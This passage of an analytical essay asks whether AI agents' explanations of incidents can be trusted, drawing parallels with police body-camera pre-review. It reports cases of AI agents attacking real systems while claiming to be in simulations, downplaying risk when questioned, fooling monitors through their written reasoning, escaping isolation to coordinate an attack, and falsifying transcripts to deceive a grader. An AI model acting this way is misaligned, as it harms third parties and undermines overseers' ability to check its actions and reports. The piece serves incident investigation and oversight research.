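These answers don't quite measure contamination as defined above. At action 1,400, the researchers asked about the model's current actions, so its answer concerned what it believed then. To measure contamination, they would have had to ask at that point what it had thought at action 70, and compare that with the answers it gave earlier, at action 70. The assessment reports no such comparison. But the decline shows the risk of waiting. An investigator who first asked just after the package went out would have heard almost only denials,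 even though the model had usually acknowledged the risk when it chose the plan.

### Commitments in other experiments

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models rate an action differently when they have just taken it. Ten models rated actions such as changing code and forwarding confidential emails. The same action appeared sometimes in the model's own previous turn and sometimes in a user's message in a fresh context. Models tended to rate the action as safer or more correct when it was in their own turn. In one test, planted comments led a model to write code with a security flaw, and the model was five times as likely to approve that code when it appeared in its own turn.

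The bias also made the ratings worse at separating working code from failing code. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the ratings scored 0.99 in a fresh context but 0.92 when the code was in the model's own previous turn. Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written the code usually changed its rating by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The effect was strongest when the model had actually produced the action, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce it.

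Khullar and colleagues' result suggests that the garden-tool agent would judge its own deletion more leniently in the original session than a fresh instance would, although they studied ratings rather than explanations and did not test long agent runs or compaction. The fresh instance may be a better judge of whether the deletion was reckless, but it isn't necessarily a better source on what the original agent believed, because pasting the log into a user's message doesn't restore the original internal state.

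Models also make up reasons for choices that they find in their own history when no reason is recorded there. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, let two models pick one of ten options partly at random and wrote the result into the conversation. The models later favoured that option in about 99 percent of cases and justified it in their explanations, whichever option it was. In a control condition, Shkolnikov supplied both a choice and a reason in advance, and the models gave back the supplied reason, so they could report a reason that was in the record.

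If the garden-tool agent's transcript contains only the deletion command, its explanation may likewise be a justification for that command. If the transcript also contains a reason written before the deletion, the agent can repeat that reason, as could anyone else who read the transcript.

An agent's plan is another kind of commitment. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers had given work to coding agents. Where the records allowed it, they compared the agent's stated plan, its tool calls, and its final message describing the work. Overall, the reports were no closer to the plan than to the work. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the work.

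An agent might report this way because its stated plan shapes its account, or it might leave out detours because the developer asked for a result and wants to know whether it is done. The comparison can't separate these explanations. It also reduced each session to a sequence of actions sorted into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands. On average, the reports mentioned only about one action in eleven, so the choice of what to mention greatly affected the account.

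### Judging the evidence out of context

The researchers also showed the tool outputs that Mythos 5 had received, one at a time, to separate instances of the same model and asked whether each output came from a real or a simulated system. They then checked how Mythos 5 had treated that evidence in its original chain of thought.

They did the same for a second model, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. The test environment had shut down the model's target machine partway through the exercise. The model went looking for the machine, reached the internet, and spent a long time testing whether it was real. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy and attacked neighbouring systems, then stopped when it recognised a real company.

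| How the evidence was classified | Mythos 5 | Internal research model, while testing the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Separate instances: real | 79% | 66% |
| Original reasoning: real | About 1% | 31% |
| Original reasoning: simulated | 72% | 38% |
| Original reasoning: ambiguous | No separate figure | 24% |
| Original reasoning: took no position | 27% | 7% |

Anthropic concludes that both models could recognise real systems but that their context biased them towards seeing simulations. This is reasonable, but the experiment has several weaknesses.

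The separate instances had to answer a direct question, while the original model was working on a task and didn't have to comment. This explains why Mythos 5 took no position in 27 percent of outputs, but not why it called the evidence simulated about 98 times out of 99 when it did take one. For the internal model, the gap is much smaller once the ambiguous and silent cases are excluded. It called about 45 percent of the remaining evidence real, compared with 66 percent of all the evidence for the separate instances, which may also have been unsure about some of it.

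The original models also had good reasons to expect a simulation. Their instructions described a fictional exercise without internet access, and part of the environment really was simulated. Suppose a security certificate is four times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After seeing it, someone who started with even odds should be 80 percent sure that the internet is real, while someone who started out 95 percent sure of a simulation should put that chance at only about 17 percent. The same evidence can therefore justify opposite verdicts without either person being biased.

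That defence weakens as evidence accumulates. After three independent pieces of evidence of the same strength, the second person should be about 77 percent sure that the internet is real. Mythos 5 had far more than three, although they would count for less if it had grounds to think somebody had copied the whole internet in detail. So its instructions can explain why it dismissed the first signs, but they don't explain its more than a thousand further actions well.

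A third weakness is that Anthropic reports no matching test with outputs from systems that really were simulated. If the separate instances would also have called most of those outputs real, the 79 percent figure is weak evidence that they can tell the difference.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour in AI models have mostly found benign explanations, which is a general reason for caution. Here, a benign explanation would be that Mythos 5 trusted its instructions too much. But the same instructions were there at the start, when it usually acknowledged the risk, so the later fall in admissions suggests that this explanation is incomplete.

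### Questions that bring about their own answers

Anthropic found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different answer from a pointed question about the internet. Follow-up questions had larger effects. When Mythos 5 acknowledged some possibility of real harm, usually in hedged terms such as a 10 percent chance, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that the environment was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent.

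In one exchange, the AI system put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. When the researchers challenged it, the system called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent, though nothing about the target had changed.

Anthropic argues that when two such answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. That may be too strong, because a person can honestly say 5 percent, think again, and honestly say 1 percent. A model may also have no settled figure and produce a new one for each question. The exchange does show that the challenge changed the account, and that an investigator who kept only the second answer would have a misleading record.

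Claude Opus 4.7 changed its answers in the other direction. During its exercise, it found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted an account. When the researchers asked at points during the attack whether the company was real, it said yes 89 percent of the time. When they asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75 percent of the time and was unsure otherwise. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not.

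The second answer is correct, but the first is probably better evidence of what Opus 4.7 believed during the attack. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcript at the point just before the attack and rerunning the model from there. Without edits, the model engaged with the company's system in about 69 percent of reruns. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate, to 67 percent. A notice forbidding access reduced it to 23 percent, mostly only to read, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's behaviour depended on whether it thought the attack was authorised, as its first answers suggested. When the researchers asked where the authorisation came from, they prompted it to consider something it had almost never considered during the run.

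An investigator can therefore use both answers, just as she could use an officer's accounts from before and after he watched the footage. If she asked only the second question, she might conclude that Opus 4.7 had known all along that it was acting without permission.

The internal research model's admissions of bias are harder to interpret. The researchers told it that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of a real internet, and asked whether that was biased. All of its answers described the reasoning as at least somewhat biased, and 60 percent described it as fully biased. In 28 percent, its conclusion also changed, to the internet being real.

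The question contained both the accusation and the evidence for it, so a model that tends to agree with people might have said yes regardless. Mythos 5, however, admitted bias in its own transcript only about 23 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, admitted it nearly every time when Anthropic gave them the same three transcripts. Anthropic found the newest model's admissions reassuring, but all three transcripts came from incidents, so the results don't show whether these models would also report bias in a transcript with sound reasoning. This is a concern because, before training, the small Qwen model that Karvonen and colleagues tested reported being influenced whether or not it had been.

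### Who will read the answer

When the researchers told Mythos 5 that its answer was a private note its operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13 to 27 percent, though most of the private answers still denied any risk. Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with humans, but says the effect is not large.

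The offer of privacy may also have acted as a leading question, because it suggests that there may be something to confess. Researchers could check this by offering the same privacy in a run where the internet really was simulated. If admissions doubled there too, the private answers would be no more accurate than the public ones.

In a fictional stock-trading scenario, Shkolnikov had two models play a trading system that had received inside information. Each model was asked about a report to a manager called Amy, and whether it had received the information. Amy either already knew about the tip or had no other source of information. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the false answer before the software picked one. When Amy did not already know, that preference was 33 percentage points higher for one model and 13 points higher for the other.

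Those averages combine positive and negative wordings of the question, which gave very different results. Amy's ignorance added 59 points for one model and 25 for the other when the question was phrased positively, but only 8 and 1 when it was phrased negatively. The effects of audience and wording therefore can't simply be added together.

The result matters for the garden-tool investigator because she has the transcript. If she tells the agent she has it, the agent may be less likely to hide something she can easily find, but it may also tailor its explanation to what it expects the transcript to show. She can't learn from Shkolnikov's experiment which effect would be larger when she asks for reasons, because the models were answering a yes-or-no question about information in front of them.

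### Details that change the account but not the conduct

In another test, Anthropic's researchers edited the tool outputs that Mythos 5 received early in its run, adding details such as certificates that made the internet look more real or more fake. Several turns later, they asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It acknowledged that possibility in 17 percent of reruns with real-looking details, 10 percent with no changes, and 3 percent with fake-looking details. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and the first two overlap, so this is only modest evidence that the details influenced the answers.

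The effect on Mythos 5's chain of thought was much clearer. When it was about to commit to uploading the package, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns with real-looking details, compared with about 11 percent without them. But it went ahead with the upload in about 45 percent of reruns in both cases. Details from a record can therefore greatly change what a model writes about its situation without changing what it does.

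The model stopped using the original route only when it was told flatly that a host was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22 percent of those reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. The simulation story therefore did affect its conduct, since the model changed course when it could no longer maintain that story.

Suppose the garden-tool agent gives one explanation before it sees the checkout errors and another afterwards. The errors came after the deletion, so they can't have caused it, though the second explanation may sound more informed. If the agent now says it had been worried about the open connections, the investigator can look for that worry in its earlier reasoning, or ask again from a point before the errors appeared.

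A transcript can also sway the people or programs that read it. Anthropic ran an automated monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.8, over the Mythos 5 transcript to see whether it would have caught the incident. With the chain of thought included, the monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results, it flagged about half. An investigator who reads the agent's explanation first may be swayed in the same way, especially if she uses another AI model to help.

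### Altered transcripts and choices the model never made

Because a transcript is text, researchers can edit it and see whether the model notices. Psychology experimenters have done something similar by secretly swapping people's choices. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two chatbot replies and then justified their choice. Some trials presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to detect 91 percent of these swaps, and many gave reasons for preferring the reply they had rejected.

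Wu then had 15 language models choose between pairs of replies, and calmly told each model that it had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always objected. The other six accepted the false claim between 4 and 33 percent of the time. In an earlier pilot, DeepSeek-V3 had rejected 99 of 100 such claims. In one case where it accepted the false claim, it had first called a reply unhelpful and repetitive, but then praised the same reply as focused and clear.

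The models had a large advantage over the people because their original answers were still in the context, while the people saw only the swapped reply. Wu therefore repeated the test with the models' earlier reasoning removed, leaving only a label for the choice. Four models became significantly more likely to accept the false claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 percent to 51.7 percent. Six models still objected almost every time.

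Showing an agent less of its record does not necessarily reduce contamination. Removing its earlier reasoning removes statements it might otherwise defend, but also removes what it needs to reject a false suggestion. An investigator who withholds part of the transcript therefore has to be especially careful about what she asserts in her questions. Even a complete record does not protect against open pressure. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but pressed it to change that choice, 13 models gave in at a median rate of 91 percent.

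In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) put text the model had not written into its own turns, whereas Wu's false claims came from the user. They first found harmless questions that a model consistently answered the same way, such as whether it preferred indie games or blockbusters. They then inserted a passage arguing for the opposite answer into the model's reasoning, at the start of its reply, or as a complete earlier turn. Afterwards, they asked the model whether any of its previous text had come from somewhere else.

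Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 percent of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never reported tampering in an unaltered conversation. With the most effective questions tested, it detected 95 percent of the insertions in its reasoning. It also often returned to its usual preference without reporting any tampering. A model can therefore be influenced by an inserted passage, or resist one, without its explanation showing it.

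The results in longer agent runs were less consistent. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to say that a coding run was their own if it had succeeded than if it had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 denied that nearly all the runs were its own, including most of its successful ones. In some tests, hidden formatting marks left by the researchers' software helped reveal the inserted text.

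An agent may write unusual things when it fails, so its statement that it did not write part of an incident transcript is weak evidence of tampering. Its acceptance of the transcript is also weak evidence that the text is genuine. If the investigator doubts that the garden-tool agent issued the deletion command, the server's own log is a better source than the agent's memory of its style.

### What a direct test would need

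Anthropic's experiments show that timing, wording and audience can affect an AI system's account of its actions, but they did not test whether reviewing the transcript first changes that account. No condition asked an instance to explain the incident without any of the transcript. The instances that answered questions about the run had the context up to that point. Separate instances judged isolated tool outputs without the transcript, but they were classifying evidence, not explaining an action.

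Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, hid one part of the record from models. They asked models such as Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave them a chance to change their answer. In some conditions the models could see their first answer, and in others the researchers had replaced it with "xx". In some conditions the models also received advice that supposedly came from another model.

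Across the different kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5 percent when it was hidden. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and it received no advice. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to people's tendency to favour an option because they have already chosen it.

Part of the difference is due to chance. When the first answer was hidden, Gemma had to choose again, and the software picked partly at random both times, so some answers would have changed anyway. The experiment shows that a model is more consistent when it can see its earlier answer, but not that hiding the answer gives a truer picture of what the model thought the first time. It also tested short factual answers from older models, not explanations of long runs.

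To test pre-review directly, researchers would need runs whose causes they had established independently, for instance by changing the transcript and rerunning the agent. They could then ask for explanations with different parts of the record available and compare their accuracy. A fresh instance with no record can only guess, so the most useful comparison is between explanations given with only the context the agent had when it acted and explanations given with later events added to that context.

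An investigator can question an AI system, then go back to the same point in the transcript and ask a different question, and be sure that the first question did not influence the second answer. A human witness cannot unsee footage or unhear a leading question. Kumaran and colleagues relied on being able to go back in this way to measure how confident a model was in its first answer without leaving any trace of the measurement in its context, which they note is impossible with people.

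If the garden-tool agent gives the same explanation in 95 of 100 attempts, the investigator has a good estimate of how that model answers that question in that context. But the 95 answers aren't independent evidence that the explanation is correct, because every instance has the same weights and may be making the same mistake.

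## What the records leave out and when they mislead

An investigator who checks an agent's account against its transcript is treating the transcript as the truth. Whether it deserves that depends on four properties, which apply to any record:

- Completeness: whether the record holds everything that bears on the question. The garden-tool transcript is incomplete if the company didn't save the agent's chain of thought.
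- Integrity: whether the contents are still what the equipment or software originally stored, or whether someone has deleted or rewritten part of them.
- Point of view: which device or program did the recording, and so what it could pick up. The database's own log shows the command that deleted customers_old, but not the list of tables the agent had read just before.
- Interpretation: what people take the record to show. A complete, unaltered transcript can still mislead someone who assumes that the reason the agent wrote down is the reason it acted.

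### What a camera misses

The Department of Justice gives several reasons why footage may be incomplete. Officers may not switch the camera on until the danger has passed, their shooting stance can block the lens, and the camera can come loose in a struggle.

Complete footage can also mislead. A camera at chest height makes people look larger and more imposing than one at eye level, and the wearer's movement can make a scene look more intense than it was. Viewers also tend to sympathise with the person whose perspective they share, who in body-camera footage is the officer. The same shooting filmed from across the street might leave a jury with a different impression. Footage can mislead the officers who watch it too. In camera conformity, people delete true details that the footage lacks because they treat an incomplete record as complete.

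### Three records of one run

The garden-tool company could have three records of the deletion, each with its own gaps.

| Record | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Instructions, tool calls and tool outputs | Text nobody saved, and anything the scaffolding never passed to the model |
| Action log kept by the database | Commands that reached the database, and when | What the agent had read, and what it did on other systems |
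| Chain of thought | Reasons the model wrote before acting | Influences the model never wrote down |

A transcript shows what happened from the model's side, so it can omit information the model never received. Ezell and colleagues mention a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because its scaffolding doesn't show it all the error messages. Someone who read only the transcript might never learn that there were other messages, and someone who read only the error log might think the agent had ignored them.

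Ezell and colleagues sort what an investigator needs into three groups:

- Activity logs: the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, including prompts, outside information such as web pages, and written reasoning.
- System documentation and access: version details, notes on recent changes to the model or scaffolding, and, for serious incidents, access to the system itself.
- Tool information: what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access, what errors occurred, and what state the tool was in before, during and after the incident.

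At the garden-tool company, the state of the database at the time would show that forty connections were open, whatever the agent's transcript contained. Notes on recent changes matter because some causes don't appear in any single run. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, which nobody could have worked out from one flattering conversation.

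The framework also matches each kind of information to the causes it can help identify. For errors in what an agent noticed, understood or decided, it lists only the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, details such as timestamps, and whatever investigators need for a rerun. That list seems too short, because investigators can't conclude that the agent overlooked the connection counts unless they know the counts were in the text it received. But the framework is right that investigators depend heavily on the written reasoning for these errors. In 2025, researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues wanted to see Copilot's reasoning because they could not tell from public information whether it had mistaken the email's hidden instructions for the user's, or had recognised them as malicious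 and complied anyway.

### Reasons the model doesn't write down

A chain of thought can't always show why a model acted, because models don't always write down what influenced them. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out conditions for a faithful record. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the conclusion. The model must reach its conclusion through the reasoning, rather than use the reasoning to justify a conclusion it had already reached. The reasoning must also disclose every important cause. They also want the steps to be logically sound, but concede that a model can reason badly and report it faithfully. Such a report is useful to an investigator because it shows the bad reasoning that led to the action.

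Barez and colleagues describe three ways in which written reasoning falls short, and they differ in how much an investigator can still learn:

- Rationalisation: the model writes a case for an answer it chose for another reason. Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice prompts so that the right answer was always in the same position. Models began to favour that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, but they never mentioned the position. Such reasoning is actively misleading.
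- Silent correction: the model makes a mistake in one step and uses the right figure later without comment. It might calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then add it up as 13. The answer is right, but the written steps don't lead to it.
- Shortcuts: the model writes out a sensible method but also relies on another one. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using stored patterns for numbers of about that size, but said it had added the digits and carried the one. Barez and colleagues call this kind of reasoning incomplete rather than false.

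A reader can spot a silent correction from the text alone. Finding a rationalisation requires changing the prompt and rerunning the model, and finding a shortcut requires looking inside the model.

The models in Turpin's experiment, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, are now very old. Reasoning models have done better but still leave a lot out. When Chen and colleagues put a supposed answer in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Other researchers have cautioned that such tests can overstate the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a more worrying pattern from 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent. If agents behave similarly, their reasoning may mention influences that look suspicious and omit those that look like ordinary help, such as the word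 "old" in the table's name.

Some reasoning may not appear in the text at all. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 frontier models and found that many could do useful computation that left no readable trace in what they wrote.

Companies' own reports on their newest models suggest that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable record. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what the three leading developers had published up to October. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that its reasoning is less useful for detecting what it is doing. The model could also complete a much wider range of tasks without writing any reasoning. Anthropic raised similar concerns about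 its most powerful models. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning was still legible and informative. However, Anthropic's tests also found less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models.

Davies and Bearman distinguish rationalisation from two other kinds of unfaithfulness. A model may need to write the text to reach its answer, even though the words don't describe the computation they support. Or it may choose words that encode information an ordinary reader can't see. No single test detects all three, so they recommend that developers publish results from several.

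Even faithful reasoning is useful only to people who can get it and understand it. Developers have reasons to withhold the raw text, such as the risk that competitors will train models on it, so a customer like the garden-tool company may have little or none. When OpenAI published excerpts of agents' reasoning from one recent case, it added plain-language interpretations beside the originals, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals alone. An investigator who relies on such interpretations also depends on their accuracy.

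### Anthropic's change of mind

Anthropic has described how it read too much into its models' reasoning. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, stated as fact what the models had believed during the security-test incidents. For example, it said Mythos 5 had believed that the public repository where it uploaded its package was part of a simulation. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and called the models' mistake arguably reasonable.

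The written reasoning supported this reading, and Anthropic had considered the parts that seemed not to fit. The July report describes how Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then argued that the 2026 date on the systems proved they were staged. Anthropic took that argument as a sincere mistake. The relevant text was there and nobody had altered it, so the problem was how to interpret it.

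In September, after its questioning and rerunning experiments, Anthropic withdrew the claim. It wrote that it should not have been so definite about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and said it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and to recklessness, meaning a readiness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm.

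Anthropic's findings leave open what Mythos 5 believed. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. It also examined 234 actions for which the model had explicitly called its environment simulated, using a tool that turns a model's activations into English. For 44 of them, or 19 percent, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. But the tool can make things up, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive by itself.

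The September tests also weakened a more hopeful conclusion from July, when Anthropic noted that its most recent model, an internal research model, stopped its attack once it recognised a real company. When the researchers reran the model from that moment, for up to ten actions each time, it backed off in only 5.5 percent of the reruns. The original transcript correctly recorded that the model stopped, but a transcript of one run can't show whether the model would usually do the same. The garden-tool investigator has this problem too, since she can't tell from a single deletion whether the agent would rarely delete the table or would do so nearly every time.

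Those reruns are also evidence that written reasoning can affect what a model does. When the researchers began the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real, the model backed off every time. When the statement said the internet was simulated, it never did. The researchers wrote those statements, so the result doesn't show that the model's own sentences have as much influence. Still, an investigator shouldn't assume that the chain of thought has no effect. She can test a particular sentence by removing it. For instance, she could delete the remark that customers_old looked like a leftover and check whether the agent still deletes the table.

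Anthropic says it still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That experience may help researchers avoid some misreadings, but it doesn't make the text more faithful.

Automated monitors can make the same mistake as human readers. Anthropic's monitor accepted that everything was simulated because of Mythos 5's reasoning, and it performed far better without that reasoning. But the monitor caught the internal research model's incident because the model had recorded in its reasoning the harm it was causing, and it flagged nothing in the messages, tool calls and results. Since reasoning can help or hinder detection, it makes sense to run a monitor both with and without it, and to have someone review the cases where the results differ.

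### Missing and falsified transcripts

A company can also miss an incident because it never looks at the right transcript. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company found those runs in August, while gathering transcripts for outside investigators, and they included a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

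Outside investigators had more trouble with an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate during a security test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' actions. They had about 1,300 transcripts, all with the raw chain of thought.

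METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of these transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In their chains of thought, which they seem to have made no effort to disguise, the agents wrote that they aimed to fool an automated grader rather than people. They wrongly expected the grader to read their transcripts. This written reasoning helped to expose false entries elsewhere in the record.

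The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search behind the figure missed some cases that the investigators found in other ways. More careful falsification would also be harder to detect. The investigators doubt it happened on a large scale, because they would have expected to see some attempts of intermediate size too, but they could not rule it out.

Gaps were more common than false entries. Most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, and some seemed to end early. None had times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To estimate how much was missing overall, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the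 message board. Few investigators measure how incomplete their records are, and this method needs only a second record to compare with the first. The garden-tool investigator could similarly pick random commands from the database's log and look for them in the transcript.

### When AI systems read the record

Many of the OpenAI transcripts were millions of words or parts of words long, far more than the three investigators could read in six days. They had AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using computing credits worth about $400,000. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check thoroughly.

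The AI readers made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. They also often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private project, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI reader review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because other agents had approved it.

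GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident and made up about 5 percent of the agents. METR found no specific case of an AI reader lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. An unrelated model would reduce the risk of shared habits, though any model could still be persuaded by what it reads. Without AI readers, the investigation could not have covered so much material in the time available.

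Anthropic also used AI models to classify its models' reasoning and answers, and could not check every result by hand. It is most confident in comparisons between conditions, because a classifier that is too strict or too lenient in one condition will usually be so in the other. Its finding that Mythos 5 carried on regardless of realistic details is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

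### Checking an account against a faulty record

Suppose the garden-tool company's logging software shortens long tool outputs before saving them. The agent received the full list of tables, but the saved copy is missing the last column, which showed forty open connections. When asked in its original session, the agent says it saw the connections and deleted the table anyway. The investigator can't find the column in the saved transcript and wrongly concludes that the agent made it up.

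The investigator then gives the saved transcript to a fresh instance, which explains that nothing in the list suggested the table was in use. This explanation matches the file but is wrong about what the original agent was shown. A monitor reading the same file would probably agree with it. That agreement wouldn't corroborate the explanation, because the fresh instance, the monitor and the investigator are all relying on the same damaged copy. A falsified entry could mislead them in the same way, and models don't reliably notice text that someone else has inserted.

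An agent can correct a transcript only if it still has text that the transcript lacks. The original session may have such text, so the investigator should keep its answers even where they contradict the transcript. A fresh instance can't correct the transcript it receives, so the investigator should first check the important entries against records the agent couldn't have changed, such as a database log on a separate machine.

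## Accountability and what an early account can reveal

An account can match a reliable record in every detail and still hide what an investigator needs to know, such as whether the officer who shot the man with the phone thought it was a gun.

Accountability means that someone has to explain their conduct in a way others can test, and faces consequences if the explanation fails. It differs from accuracy, which means that an account agrees with what happened. If an officer copies his report from the footage of a shooting, the report will match the footage whether or not he had good reason to shoot, so comparing the two no longer tests his explanation.

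### Why an officer's perception matters in court

The legal standard for police use of force comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Graham v. Connor* (1989). According to his own evidence, Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a queue, hurried out and asked the friend to take him elsewhere. An officer named Connor found this suspicious and stopped the car. Other officers arrived, handcuffed Graham, ignored the friend's explanation, threw Graham headfirst into a police car and refused to let him have any juice. They let him go when Connor learned that nothing had happened at the shop. By then Graham had a broken foot, a bruised forehead and an injured shoulder.

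The lower courts rejected his claim under a test that asked, among other things, whether the officers had acted in good faith or "maliciously and sadistically". The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that force during a stop or arrest is lawful if it is objectively reasonable given the facts confronting the officers, whatever their motives. Judges and juries must judge the force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, and allow for split-second decisions. They consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or trying to escape.

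Supporters of early accounts often cite Graham v. Connor to show that the officer's own perception matters. Training material from FLETC, which trains federal law enforcement officers, seems to contradict this. It says the real officer's subjective beliefs are not relevant because the standard is an imaginary reasonable officer. Connor may honestly have thought Graham was a shoplifter, but a court asks whether a reasonable officer could have thought so.

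Both can be right, because what an officer perceived is different from what he concluded. Connor saw a man hurry into a shop and straight out again. A court needs to know what he saw to judge how a reasonable officer would have acted in his position, but it doesn't have to accept his conclusion about shoplifting. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) describes the relevant facts as those "then known to the officer". An officer who watches the video before giving his account may include facts he learned only from the video. Motive can also matter indirectly, since *Graham* allows a jury to consider an officer's ill will towards someone when deciding whether to believe his account.

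*Barnes* also affects how much of an encounter the account should cover. Felix, an officer near Houston, had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes started to drive away, Felix jumped onto the doorsill. Two seconds later, unable to see into the car, he began shooting and killed Barnes. The lower courts considered only those two seconds and ruled for Felix. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach, because earlier events can make the same movement look either threatening or harmless. An investigator therefore needs to know what the officer noticed during the whole encounter, including before the danger began.

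### The arguments for an early account

One argument for taking an officer's account before he watches the video is that he might lie. An officer who has used force wrongly has a reason to misdescribe it, and he risks contradicting the footage if he hasn't seen it. If he watches first, he can fit his story to the footage and, Farber adds, prepare an explanation for each inconsistency. She cites the case of Jason Van Dyke, a Chicago officer who shot a teenager, Laquan McDonald, sixteen times in 2014. More than a year later, the authorities released a video that conflicted with Van Dyke's account, and a jury eventually convicted him of second-degree murder.

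An early account is a better check on claims about events than on claims about belief. If an officer falsely says that a man lunged at him, the footage may show the man standing still. But "I thought he was reaching for a gun" fits almost any footage in which the man's hands move, so a dishonest officer can safely say it before or after watching. The officer also probably has a rough idea of what his camera filmed, because he was at the scene.

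The argument from preservation applies to honest officers too. Its premises are that a court needs to know what the officer perceived, that his account is evidence of this, and that the footage can change his account. The experiments on memory support the last premise, though the evidence about state of mind is thin. The argument also has support within policing, where Calibre Press makes it from an officer's point of view and points out that footage often contains facts known only in hindsight. Stress may have distorted the officer's first account, but watching the video can't make it better evidence of what he perceived.

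Farber's third argument is that an officer who saw a shooting is a witness and should follow the rules police apply to other witnesses. Investigators are trained not to reveal one witness's account to another, and to get a description of a suspect before showing photographs. The American Civil Liberties Union has also campaigned against pre-review. Farber cites a scorecard of camera policies by two advocacy groups, the Leadership Conference and Upturn, as evidence that many departments already forbid pre-review after uses of force.

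In a debate quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Officer Review of Body-Worn Camera Recordings*, the law professor Seth Stoughton argues that pre-review makes reports less accurate, risks weakening the legal standard and invites public controversy. Most experiments found that footage makes reports more accurate about the event, so his claim about accuracy is true only if it means accuracy about what the officer perceived.

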